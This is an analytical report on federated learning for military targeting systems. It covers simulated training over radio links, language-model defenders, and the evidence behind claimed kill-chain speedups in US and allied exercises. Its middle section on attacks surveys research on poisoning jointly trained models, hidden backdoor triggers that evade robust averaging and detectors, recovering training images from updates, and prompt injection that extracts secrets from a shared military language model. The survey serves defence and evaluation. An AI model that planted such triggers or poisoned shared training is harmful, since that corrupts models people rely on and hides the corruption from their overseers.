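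Federated training was faster because four computers shared the work. Together they used 8 computer-hours, compared with 4.5 for central training, and a headquarters with a graphics processor could probably have trained the model faster than either method did. The equipment also differed, with the company listing a workstation for central training and four rented cloud machines for federated training. None of the training ran on a drone, where it would use battery power needed for flying and filming.

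Transfer time explains most of the extra 80 minutes that the company measured with the slower link. Each transfer is about 16 megabytes and takes roughly three and a half minutes at 600 kilobits per second, so ten rounds of uploads and downloads take 71 minutes. If all four drones had to share one Link 16 net, the same exchanges would take about 25 hours.

### Real networks are slower than the formulas

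Hayek, Murthy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Assumptions*, replaced the simulated network with a real one. They connected six Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers, to a server over 5G, Wi-Fi and Ethernet cable. The computers jointly learned to classify small pictures of things such as cats and lorries. The team ran 150 experiments of 200 rounds each, which took more than 350 hours.

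In the 5G set-up that was compared with the other networks, one computer using the network alone could upload at 22.9 megabits per second, so the 2.9-megabyte model should take about 1 second to send. With six computers taking part, an upload took 4.4 seconds on average, because several often finished training together and competed for the channel. When four phones added other traffic to a differently configured 5G network, the time spent communicating in each round rose from 3.7 to 6.6 seconds.

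Researchers who lack a real network often estimate transmission times from formulas for an ideal channel. Hayek and colleagues found that uploads took much longer than these formulas predicted. A formula came close only when they fed it detailed readings from the running network. In *FLEET*, Abu Hamdan, Che and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem on an emulated network, where real software runs over artificial links. Competing traffic lengthened communication, especially when it came in bursts rather than a smooth flow. Headquarters traffic probably comes in bursts too, since many units report at once when fighting starts. The simulation of 16 radios left out competing traffic, so its 10-second rounds may be optimistic.

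Communication took up 27 per cent of each round on 5G, 9 per cent on Wi-Fi and 3 per cent on Ethernet. Eliminating communication time would have shortened training on 5G by only about a quarter, because the small computers spent most of their time calculating. On a slower tactical radio, communication would take longer than calculation. The computers were also stationary, in a laboratory without jamming, so the test gives little idea of how often links would fail in battle.

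In about 70 per cent of the experiments, the same computer was almost always the last to finish a round. In the others, the last to finish varied among several computers. An aggregator can deal with a permanently slow computer by giving it less work, but that won't help much if the slowest computer changes from round to round.

An earlier demonstration addressed units that are too weak to train a model alone. According to DAIS's *Federated Learning in a Resource Constrained Networked Environment*, researchers from IBM and two universities showed in 2019 that loosely connected, low-power devices could share the training and combine their results into a working model. DAIS gives no figures for accuracy, network traffic or training time, so its account does not show how well the arrangement works.

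### Learning to route messages

Joint training might also speed up the network that carries the targeting data. In *EdgeAgentX*, Ray (2025) simulated 20 vehicles or soldiers whose radios use reinforcement learning to choose channels, power levels and relay routes. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward. Here the reward rises with data delivered and falls with delay and lost messages.

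Messages took about 25 milliseconds to reach the command post's gateway when the radios shared their models and learned to coordinate, compared with about 30 when they shared models without learning to coordinate, 40 when each radio learned alone, and 20 when a single controller had a view of the whole network. The coordinated radios also delivered about 20 per cent more data than the next best arrangement, excluding the single controller. Their performance stabilised after about 150 practice episodes of 100 simulated seconds each, a little over four hours in total, compared with nearly 300 episodes for radios learning alone.

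Saving 15 milliseconds per message would make no noticeable difference to a 20-minute engagement. Even if a chain needed 1,000 messages one after another, the total saving would be 15 seconds. The extra capacity may be more useful, because a crowded network can delay a picture by minutes. Ray did not simulate sensors, targets or weapons, so the study can't show whether this happens.

Ray describes the system as fully distributed, but its training method evaluates each radio's actions using the situation and actions of all the others. That information has to be shared during training, even if each radio later acts alone. The study doesn't make clear how much traffic this creates.

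### Language models defending a perimeter

A force can also decentralise decisions without decentralising learning. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) did this in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, using large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) without further training. In their simulation, four defenders try to stop two or four intruders from entering a protected area within 40 seconds. Language models choose the tasks on both sides, and conventional software handles the steering.

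The defenders got their tasks in one of three ways: a commander's model assigned them, the defenders bid for them in an automatic auction, or each defender chose independently. Across four network conditions, at least one intruder got through in 32 per cent of episodes with the commander's model, 29 per cent with independent choice and 15 per cent with the auction.

Decentralising the decisions therefore made little difference by itself, and the 3-point gap between the commander and the independent defenders could easily be due to chance. The results depended more on whether the defenders agreed on who would do what. On a perfect network, two or more independent defenders chose the same task in 68 per cent of checks, whereas defenders using the auction never chose the same task.

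Poor communications hurt the commander's team most. A short radio range raised its failure rate by 18 percentage points, and defenders received only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed their tasks. The auction team's failure rate fell by 2 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. A defender that lost contact could still act on its own bids.

But the commander's team had another weakness. Its model, the cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, assigned scouting for intruders in only 16 of more than 39,000 tasks. A more capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, cut the commander's failures on a perfect network from 15 in 60 episodes to 8. Some of the commander's disadvantage may therefore come from the model rather than from central control.

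The experiment also tested disguised intruders, a problem similar to new camouflage on launchers. Ullah and colleagues gave the models pictures of the objects in the air, then replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from stuffed birds. Two teams using the more capable model had destroyed 20 and 14 of 20 undisguised intruders, but they destroyed only 4 and 2 of the disguised ones. After the researchers added one sentence warning that some intruders might look like birds, each team destroyed 14.

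In this test, a warning of a few dozen bytes achieved, without retraining, much of what would otherwise have required a model update. It worked only for the capable model, while the cheap model still often ignored the disguised intruders. Somebody also had to know about the disguise before writing the warning. Each team played only five episodes with each set of pictures.

The simulation paused while the models generated their answers and counted each answer as taking 0.1 seconds. The cheap model actually took 2 seconds, typically, and the capable one 5.7 seconds. Without the pause, the capable model's decisions would have used information nearly 6 seconds old in a 40-second contest.

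### What the experiments timed

| Study | Accuracy or success | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton and Jakubisin | Telling two kinds of signal apart | Bits the radios tried to send | None; the rounds have a fixed length |
| Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Finding seven kinds of target | Size of updates, with a speed limit in one test | Training |
| Hayek and colleagues | Classifying everyday pictures | Link speeds | Training, uploads and downloads |
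| Abu Hamdan and colleagues | Classifying pictures | Data sent and received | Communication |
| Ray | Reward for running the network well | Data delivered per second | Message delay and length of training |
| Ullah and colleagues | Keeping intruders out | Share of orders that arrived | Model response time |
| DAIS | No figures | No figures | No figures |

None of these studies measured sensor-to-shooter time, however it is defined. The training times belong to the model-update cycle and are only a small part of it. If an update takes 20 days, the 3 hours 20 minutes of training over slow links is 0.7 per cent of that time.

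To measure an effect on engagements, researchers would have to give similar teams of operators an old model, a centrally updated one and a jointly trained one. They would time each case from the sensor's detection to the order to fire, and count the second looks, missed launchers and lorries wrongly nominated as targets.

### Twenty papers and no field trial

Other military uses of machine learning also lack field tests. The NATO research group SAS-181 reviewed 20 papers on reinforcement learning as an aid to military decisions. Vasankari, one of the review's authors, reports that all 20 describe software trained in simulators and that none includes a test in real conditions. Nearly all the research teams had built their own simulator, which makes their results hard to compare. The group considered only public papers with at least one author from its member nations, so it would have missed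 secret trials. The papers did not focus on federated learning, but in their simulations, as in those of jointly trained radios, software can learn to exploit rules that leave out something important.

One of the 20 papers, which Vasankari co-wrote, shows how coarse such a simulator can be. Two sides with three warships each fight in the northern Baltic, on a map divided into squares about 5 kilometres wide. One learning method mostly sent its ships straight at the enemy, winning 34 per cent of its trials, losing 12 per cent and drawing the rest. Another learned to hide ships among the islands while others scouted, which resembles real coastal tactics. Each step of the simulation represents 15 minutes, so a launcher that stays put for 12 minutes could appear, fire and leave between two steps. This simulator therefore could not show the value of saving a minute.

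Vasankari's view that data are the main limit on military AI is based partly on a project that used 1,299 sonar images of the Baltic seabed supplied by the Finnish Navy. The best combination of models sorted the images into mines or mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks with 73 per cent accuracy, lower than in studies that used cleaner or artificial images. This difference is a reason for caution about the 95.6 per cent accuracy that the simulated radios achieved on artificial signals. Vasankari's view rests largely on small projects and reviews of other people's work, and may apply less to countries with much larger archives.

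Vasankari's dissertation recommends federated learning to allies but doesn't test it on military data. Joint training also requires units to have saved their data. On a ten-day visit to Ukraine in July 2025, Vasankari met only a few companies that said they focused on collecting field data to improve their models. The drone pilots' stations could record video, but nobody seemed to be using the recordings in a coordinated way.

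## Attacks on jointly trained models

In the training experiments described so far, no unit sent falsified updates. In war, the enemy may capture a drone or break into its computer and then take part in the training. It may also stage scenes for uncompromised sensors to photograph, or use the updates to work out what the units have seen.

Central training has the same kinds of weaknesses, but in different places. The central computer holds everything an attacker would want to steal, though a force can guard it closely and its engineers can inspect the training images. In joint training, every unit has some influence over the model, and nobody outside a unit sees its images.

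### False updates

Suppose four honest units return 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, and a captured unit returns 10. The average is 2.8, far from what any honest unit learned. The captured unit can pull the average further away by overstating how many images it has, which increases its weight in federated averaging.

Robust averaging limits the damage. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main versions. The aggregator can take the median, here 1.0, or drop the highest and lowest values and average the rest, which gives 1.03. A third method, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. All three methods rely on false updates looking unusual. According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), newer attacks use updates that look plausible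 but still push the model in the wrong direction.

A captured unit can also send false data to a central system, but it cannot set the model's parameters directly, and an engineer may notice that something labelled "launcher" is actually a fuel tanker. Nobody can spot such an error by reading an update of several million numbers.

### Hidden triggers

Sabotage that ruins a model's accuracy shows up in tests, but a hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find because the model works normally until a certain pattern appears. It then gives the answer the attacker chose. For example, it might recognise every launcher except those with a particular mark on the roof. Researchers measure attack success as the share of inputs containing the pattern for which the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

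*TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) simulates 200 drones that learn without a server, 40 of them malicious. Each of the 100 rounds involves ten drones picked at random, so on average two are malicious. In the paper's proposed defence, each drone breaks its update down into slowly and rapidly varying patterns, much as software does when it compresses a photograph, and keeps only those that matter most for the main task. Attackers who imitate honest updates tend to confine their changes to a narrow band of patterns, much of which the defence discards.

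Attack success stayed below 20 per cent with the defence. Accuracy fell by about 5 per cent on small colour pictures and hardly at all on handwritten characters. Huang and Yang show the success rate without any defence only as curves, so the exact improvement is hard to state. They found robust averaging largely ineffective, and sometimes worse than no defence. Keeping 10 per cent of the patterns cut attack success to about 15 per cent, but keeping 30 per cent let the trigger partly survive, and keeping 5 per cent badly damaged the model. None of the pictures came from drones, and a real swarm would exchange updates between whichever drones were in range, not between ten picked at random.

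In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023), 60 simulated computers learned to read handwritten digits by exchanging updates with their neighbours. With three computers compromised, the models still read 97 per cent of normal digits correctly, but the trigger worked 99 per cent of the time. Dropping the extreme values did not help. Strictly limiting how far neighbours' updates could move a computer's model, with a looser limit on its own updates, reduced attack success to zero even with six computers compromised. Accuracy was still 96 per cent.

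Without a server, a false update first reaches only the attacker's neighbours and has to spread from there, which makes the attack harder than one against a single aggregator. But a forward drone is probably easier to capture than a well-guarded server. Networks with a few highly connected computers were the most vulnerable, which suggests that a force should protect its relay vehicles especially well. Lost updates also helped the attacker in the earlier stages of training, so jamming honest units could strengthen the attack.

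### Deceiving honest sensors

The enemy can corrupt training data without capturing anything, by putting out decoys or by disguising launchers as civilian lorries so that operators label them wrongly. Honest units then train on the false data and send in their updates. Li, Yu and colleagues point out that such updates may look normal, so methods that search for unusual updates can miss them.

The same decoys would fool a central system at first. But its engineers could compare the drone's photographs with a satellite picture of the same field, whereas in joint training each unit can check only its own images.

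False position reports are another form of deception. *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) simulates a drone fleet in which some members send false positions and corrupted updates. Collision rates exceeded 40 per cent with plain averaging and stayed at or below 6 per cent with a design that combined robust averaging with regional groups. Because the design changed several things at once, the result does not show how much robust averaging contributed.

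The enemy can also attack a model meant to detect deception. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten drones that jointly learn to recognise false GPS signals. Two captured drones teach the shared model to accept false signals that carry a trigger. A model trained without the attack accepted 64 per cent of these signals, so the detector was already weak. The attack raised the acceptance rate to 88 per cent, while overall accuracy fell only from 71 to 69 per cent. The acceptance rate reached 94 per cent when the aggregator gave more weight to drones that reported higher accuracy and the captured drones claimed 99 per cent.

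In the defence, the aggregator alters its own trusted signals in ways a trigger might, tests every submitted model on them, and gives less weight to models that do unusually badly. This reduced the figure to 61 per cent.

### Recovering images from updates

Keeping images on the drone does not guarantee that they stay secret. An update records how the training images changed the model, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the images from it. If only one image activates a particular part of the network, the corresponding part of the update is essentially a scaled copy of that image.

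Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover such images, subtract their effect from the update and then look for others that this exposes. An aggregator that followed the rules and merely studied the updates recovered 99.7 per cent of the photographs in batches of 64 and 94.7 per cent in batches of 128, but only 17.5 per cent in batches of 256. If it altered the model before sending it out, it could recover 98 per cent of a batch of 300.

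The method recovers unusual images first, which is worrying for armed forces because a photograph of new camouflage may well be the most unusual in the batch. But the attack works only if units send an update after every training step and the model's first layer connects every pixel to every neuron. Most image recognisers lack such a layer, but *ARES* (2026) describes an attack by a malicious server that also works on the convolutional networks common in image recognition. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), recovery becomes much harder when units train for many steps before sending an update. Units that do this to save radio capacity therefore also protect their images, although *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes attacks in which a malicious server tries to get round this protection.

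Even an attacker who cannot obtain the images may learn from a model update whether a particular photograph was in the training data, or what kind of terrain a unit has been working in.

Researchers disagree about whether removing the server improves privacy. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, argue that any participant can then see as much as the server could, so privacy is at best equal. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) reports that a single attacker can often reconstruct the data of many others, some of them several links away. Li, Yu and colleagues cite an analysis in which serverless learning leaks less, provided that the units solve one shared optimisation problem instead of averaging separately trained models. For a force that uses plain averaging, it seems safer to assume that removing the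 server does not improve privacy. A captured drone that has exchanged updates with its neighbours holds information about their images, whereas one that reported to an aggregator holds its own images and the shared model.

In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) consider allies who jointly train a language model. They warn that a partner could question the finished model until it reveals secrets such as missile locations. A partner could also spread false information through the model, disrupt its reasoning, or benefit from it while contributing nothing. As countermeasures, they propose jointly developed security policies and expert-supervised wargames in which language models attack and defend the system. The paper reports no experiments on the attacks or the countermeasures. The risk of revealing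 secrets is still plausible, since a model can memorise parts of its training data, and hiding the updates would not stop a partner from questioning the finished model.

### Secrecy against inspection

Secure aggregation hides each update but still lets the aggregator calculate the total. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes a version in which pairs of units agree on random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three allied units have the values 4, 6 and 5. The first and second agree on 20, the second and third on 7, and the first and third on 3. In each pair, the first one listed adds the number and the other subtracts it, so the three units send 27, −7 and −5. The total is still 15 and the average 5, but the aggregator can't work out each unit's original value.

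If the enemy controls the third ally's computer and uses 500 instead of 5, the computer sends 490 and the average becomes 170. The aggregator can detect the error but not which ally caused it, and it can't take a median because the separate values are hidden from it. A subtler attack might leave the total looking normal. If a weak link loses the third message, the other two add up to 20 instead of 10, and the units need extra messages to remove the leftover random numbers.

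*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that robust averaging usually assumes access to raw or lightly processed updates. *RAIN* (2026) goes further, describing a "fundamental incompatibility between privacy and robustness" when units add noise and hide their identities. But it then proposes a way to achieve both by dividing the work between two servers. Two allies could each run one, as long as they trust that the same enemy won't hack both. The conflict may therefore be more a practical problem of resources and trust than a fundamental one.

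With added noise, each unit changes its update by random amounts before sending it. Differential privacy, the usual standard, requires that for any possible result

probability with a given item ≤ e^ε × probability without it

where the item may be one image or all of a unit's data. If ε is 0.1, including the item makes any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, so an observer learns little about it. The noise partly cancels in the average, where its typical size is that of one unit's noise divided by the square root of the number of units. With 1,000 phones, 3 per cent of it remains. With 20 vehicles it is 22 per cent, and with four allies 50 per cent. Small coalitions therefore lose more accuracy for the same secrecy. Noise is also a poor defence against triggers. In Huang and Yang's tests, a weak dose gave practically no protection.

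Digital signatures show which unit sent an update and that nobody changed it on the way. This stops an enemy from inventing extra units, but a captured drone can still sign false updates with its own valid key.

### An honest unit in an unusual place

If the four units in the earlier example, with the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, are all in the desert, and a fifth, honest unit in a forest sends 3.0, the median is still 1.0. The shared model therefore learns nothing from the forest unit's data. The aggregator receives one update unlike the others, as it would if the enemy had captured the unit, and has no other information to distinguish the two cases.

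Jedrzejczak and colleagues measured this problem. When all the drones had similar data, their defence flagged every update from the captured drones and 0.3 per cent of those from honest ones. When the share of false signals in each drone's data varied from 19 to 59 per cent, the defence flagged only 8 per cent of the captured drones' updates. With a range of 12 to 72 per cent, it flagged none. A stricter threshold in the 19 to 59 per cent case caught 39 per cent of the captured drones' updates, but also flagged 11.8 per cent of honest ones. With eight honest drones and two captured ones, more than half of the flagged updates would have come from honest drones.

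Verma and colleagues propose that coalition members accept a partner's data or model only if its quality and value both pass a threshold. A poisoned contribution may well pass on value, because they measure value by the change in the model's decisions. The quality check would then have to catch it. For shared data, that check partly depends on whether the material agrees with what the partners have already accepted, so genuine pictures of new camouflage might fail. The aggregator could judge better if it knew where each unit was and what it had seen, but units often want to keep this secret.

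### What the checks cost in time

The automatic checks can be quick. Jedrzejczak and colleagues' defence took 38.6 milliseconds per round, or less than half a second over all 12 rounds, compared with 1 millisecond per round for plain averaging. But their model had only 3,329 parameters, and the defence required someone to collect a trusted set of labelled signals for the aggregator.

Defences can also slow the learning itself, as the limits on neighbours' updates did in Syros and colleagues' experiment. For the 20 units and the 27.6-megabyte model in the earlier example, each extra round takes about 15 minutes on a 10-megabit link and most of a day on Link 16. Fifty extra rounds would take half a day on the 10-megabit link and about six weeks on Link 16.

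Testing before release probably takes longest. An ordinary accuracy test can miss a trigger completely, as it did with the poisoned digit readers, which scored 97 per cent. Jedrzejczak and colleagues could test for triggers in each of eight signal measurements, but no such short list exists for the marks that might appear on a vehicle. Testers have to try many possibilities, and passing every test would not prove that the model has no trigger.

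In the earlier camouflage example, skipping the collection of images cut an update from 20 days to 15. If the extra checks take three days, the update takes 18 days and the model is out of date 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. If they take five, the update takes 20 days again, and any legal review of the changed model would add to that. Commanders could skip the checks when an update is urgent, but urgent updates are also the hardest to check. Testing whether a model recognises new camouflage requires trusted pictures of it, and the units that took them may be unable or forbidden to send them.

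## Field exercises and the audits that check them

Field exercises test much of what simulations leave out, because soldiers have to make real radios, software and guns work together in heat, dust and mud. The armed forces that run them have reported large time savings, such as cuts from 20 minutes to 20 seconds and from 12 hours to one minute. Auditors who examined the American programmes in 2025 and 2026 found that the Pentagon had no agreed way of measuring its progress. They looked at plans, budgets and rules, and did not check the times reported from exercises, which cover only a few engagements.

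### Twenty seconds in Arizona

At Project Convergence in September 2020, after six weeks of work in the Arizona desert, the US Army demonstrated a largely automated kill chain to senior officers and reporters. C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* describes one engagement. Satellites photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus picked out the target. A second program, FIRESTORM, recommended a weapon. An operator approved the choice, and a cannon fired at the target from 40 kilometres away.

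Army officials said that such methods had cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET defines that time as running from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, who ran the Army's modernisation command, claims "less than 20 seconds" for a longer interval, from detection by a satellite or drone until the artillery opens fire. Murray's version leaves the gun crew almost no time to receive the order and aim.

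Both versions leave out the shell's flight time. At an average of 400 metres per second, a shell takes 100 seconds to travel 40 kilometres. With the flight included, the total time falls from 21 minutes 40 seconds to 2 minutes. That would still be a large gain, but by a factor of about 11 instead of 60.

The baseline is also imprecise. According to Fox News, developers said the process had taken "as much as 20 minutes" and now took "as little as 20-seconds in some cases", which compares the slowest old case with the fastest new one. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* reports a more cautious aim of cutting the time from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. C4ISRNET reports that the result depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. None of these accounts gives an average or the number of attempts.

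Roque (2020), who watched the demonstration for Janes, wrote that the Army had apparently met its 20-second goal, though the events were hard to follow. The demonstration also had several misfires, and people at the site began to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. If three missions in four take 20 seconds but the fourth fails and takes the old 20 minutes, the average is 5 minutes 15 seconds.

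Murray called the technologies "very immature" and said that programmers were rewriting software every night to fix problems. An Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus was still becoming more accurate, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. It is unclear whether the 20 seconds ever included this drone check.

### Scarlet Dragon

The 18th Airborne Corps, an American headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice, began its Scarlet Dragon exercises in the same year and has held several a year since. In the first, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open on the corps's base, and a Marine missile unit then struck it. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill said in 2024 that the "digital target pass" had taken 743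 minutes in the first exercise and now took less than one.

Cogbill's phrase seems to refer to the transfer of target data between systems, which is only part of the kill chain. The 12-hour baseline comes from the first attempt to connect unfamiliar software across two services. We can use it to measure how much the corps improved its own system, but soldiers with a telephone could presumably have passed on the tank's position much faster.

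For *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

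The comparison is hard to interpret because the 2003 cell worked in a war, over a whole country, with civilians and friendly troops to avoid, while the corps achieved its result in exercises. Probasco does not say how many targets the corps handled or how often it was wrong. Her aim was to explain how it built its software, and she deliberately left out operational details because the system is in use. The study is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but not that 20 people could have replaced 2,000 in Iraq.

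Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If all 20 members of the cell did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Probasco also provides some of the little public evidence about errors. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off because accuracy had fallen. These operators were checking the software's output, at least when its mistakes were visible, but the number of errors they missed is unknown.

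Other runs connected more forces. In one, described in Army Times' *Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*, participants searched 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia and dropped two bombs on range targets. In a more recent run, according to the Department of War, a rocket unit received targeting data through Maven while it practised loading its launcher onto a transport aircraft. Both are evidence that the connections work, but neither account includes timings.

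### Three minutes in Morocco, and targets per day

The US Army used Maven again at African Lion 2026, an exercise with about 30 partner nations. The operations centre in Agadir was hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that his team had taken three minutes to make a decision that "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

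Three minutes is believable for a single decision in a well-staffed headquarters, where CBS saw dozens of people at work. The figure of two or three hours is an officer's recollection of how long a similar decision might have taken, so the apparent 40- to 60-fold gain is based on a guess. Staff, training and procedures may also have changed in five years.

Some commands report the number of targets they process instead of the time each one takes. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, collected several of these figures in its April 2025 report *Defense Command and Control*. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from a series of Pentagon experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps's targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during a real operation, and its officials believed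 advanced AI might raise this to 5,000. Planners of Dynamic Front 2026, a multinational artillery exercise in Europe, used a figure of 1,500 a day.

The first two figures are results that commands reported, the 5,000 is a hope, and the 1,500 is a planning assumption. At 1,500 a day, a new target arrives every 58 seconds. At 30 decisions an hour, the rate in the earlier queuing example, one post staffed day and night can handle 720 cases a day. Seven such posts would only just keep up with 5,000. Each target can still wait a long time when the daily total is high, because many targets can be in the queue at once.

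The British Army tested ASGARD, a project that connects sensors and strike weapons through shared software, in Estonia in May 2025. The project is meant to help the army double its lethality by 2027 and triple it by 2030. Lethality depends on the number and quality of weapons as well as speed, so reaching that goal would not show how much time the network had saved.

### From one howitzer to a division

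Trials of NGC2, the US Army's new command network, grew from a single gun to a whole division in ten months. In the first, Ivy Sting 1, held in Colorado in September 2025, the 4th Infantry Division used the new software to fire a howitzer sooner than it had planned (Breaking Defense, 2025). An observer on a hill sent the target, and the howitzer fired one round.

Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* reports that gun crews were "digitally ready" in under 30 seconds. This is the time taken to connect a gun to the network, before any target appears. The article also reports that crews with the older software often spent time fixing their connections, but it gives no figure for how long. At the next trial, an artillery commander said that getting three guns into position took about ten minutes or less.

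The Ivy Sting 2 exercise in November 2025 used three guns, a drone and a model that recognised vehicles. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing, a reporter asked how much faster the model made the chain from sensor to shooter. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, replied that it did make them faster, but that he had no measurement of how much. He said they had tried it on one target, and that "we kind of know where that target is".

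Joe Welch, the official in charge of NGC2, said the gain was hard to quantify because it depended on the target and the conditions. He argued that even false detections save time, since soldiers can reject a marked spot faster than they can search a whole image. This is plausible when false alarms are few and the model rarely misses anything. Otherwise, soldiers must also search the unmarked parts of the image or accept the model's misses.

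Later trials added more forces. In February 2026, a howitzer fired at a target that the Marine Corps supplied through its own data, and Australian and British forces connected to the network for the first time, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That winter, the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii also fired a fully digital mission. The U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* says that the prototype "dramatically shortens the sensor-to-shooter timeline" but gives no figure. In May, the 4th Infantry Division took the system into the field for Ivy Mass. An officer quoted in the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* praised how quickly soldiers and companies could fix problems together.

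The series ended in July 2026 with Project Convergence Capstone 6 in the California desert. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* describes a ten-day event, partly live and partly simulated, with about 10,000 participants, more than 90 technologies and concepts, and an opposing force. It was the most demanding of the trials and the best opportunity to measure speed. A participating officer said in the U.S. Army's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* that the event let the Army evaluate "how quickly data moves across the network". The Army's summary on DVIDS reported that NGC2 shortens the kill chain and lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but it gave no times.

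| Exercise | Reported speed | Start and end | Baseline | Number of trials | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence, 2020 | 20 minutes to 20 seconds | Data collected to order given | Earlier practice, apparently at its slowest | Not given | Army officials, in C4ISRNET |
| Project Convergence, 2020 | Under 20 seconds | Detection to opening fire | "Tens of minutes" | "Some success" | Murray, in Breaking Defense |
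| Scarlet Dragon, 2020–2024 | 743 minutes to under 1 | "Digital target pass", not defined | The first run | One at first; later number not given | Cogbill, in Army Times |
| ASGARD, 2025 | Goal of doubling lethality | Does not apply | The army's earlier lethality | Does not apply | British Army |
| Ivy Sting 1, 2025 | Under 30 seconds | Connecting a gun to the network | Older software, no figure | Not given | Defence Industry Europe |
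| Ivy Sting 2, 2025 | "Faster", no figure | Not given | Not given | One known target | Ellis, in the U.S. Army transcript |
| Dynamic Front, 2026 | 1,500 targets a day | Does not apply | None | Does not apply | Exercise planners |
| African Lion, 2026 | Two or three hours to 3 minutes | One decision, limits not given | An officer's estimate | One | Leonguerrero, in CBS News |
| Capstone 6, 2026 | Shorter, no figure | Not given | Older systems | Not given | US Army, on DVIDS |

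Each of these figures measures something different, so they can't be averaged or used to rank the systems. The most precise figures come from small demonstrations, and the largest and most realistic exercise produced no public figure.

### Easy targets and uncounted errors

If software passes a target from a satellite to a gun in 20 seconds even once, the computers and radios can work that fast, and any longer delay in later runs must come from somewhere else. The exercises were also meant to improve the equipment, and stopping to repair software is sensible for that purpose. But officials are wrong to use such a run to predict what would happen in war.

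The targets were often easy to identify. Before Ivy Sting 2, the team spent a week training its model on hulks, old vehicles that soldiers use for target practice, and the model then identified one of them as a tank. A model can do this by learning what a few wrecks on one range look like. The test gave the software little opportunity to confuse a tank with a lorry, and Ellis said he wanted to add more targets so that it would have to tell them apart.

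According to the trade magazine COTS Journal, in an account that promotes the companies involved, the same AI models also compared images from before and after the shelling to confirm the hit. This saves time, but the model that chose the target is an unreliable check on whether the choice was right, because if it mistook a lorry for a tank, it may well report a destroyed tank.

Approval is also easier on a firing range. Nobody lives there, so lawyers and commanders have little civilian harm to weigh, and at Ivy Sting 2 the Army controlled both the ground and the airspace. An exercise can therefore shorten approval, often the slowest step in the chain, without any help from software.

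The links mostly worked because nobody tried very hard to break them. During Ivy Sting 2, the division's command posts were side by side in a training complex. The Army planned to bring in a full team of hackers and jammers for Ivy Mass the following May, and Capstone 6 had a determined opposing force. Those later trials were probably much closer to war, so the lack of published times is more frustrating.

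None of the reported speeds comes with an error rate. Software with a true error rate of 10 per cent would still have about a 4 per cent chance of picking the right target in all 30 engagements of an exercise. Thirty successes therefore can't rule out an error rate of nearly one in ten, and most of the reported speeds seem to come from far fewer runs. To estimate errors, the organisers would have to place decoys and civilian vehicles among the targets and record every wrong nomination, including those that operators rejected.

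The foreign forces at Capstone 6 came from Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, the four countries with which the United States shares intelligence most freely, so exchanging data with them is a weak test of whether the network would work in a larger coalition.

### What the auditors found

GAO's April 2025 report, which took more than two years, found that the Pentagon had asked for over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in that year's budget but had no framework to guide the spending or track progress. Officials at several regional and specialist commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The services were building separate systems, and GAO expected that without clearer direction the Pentagon would connect its forces much more slowly, "if at all".

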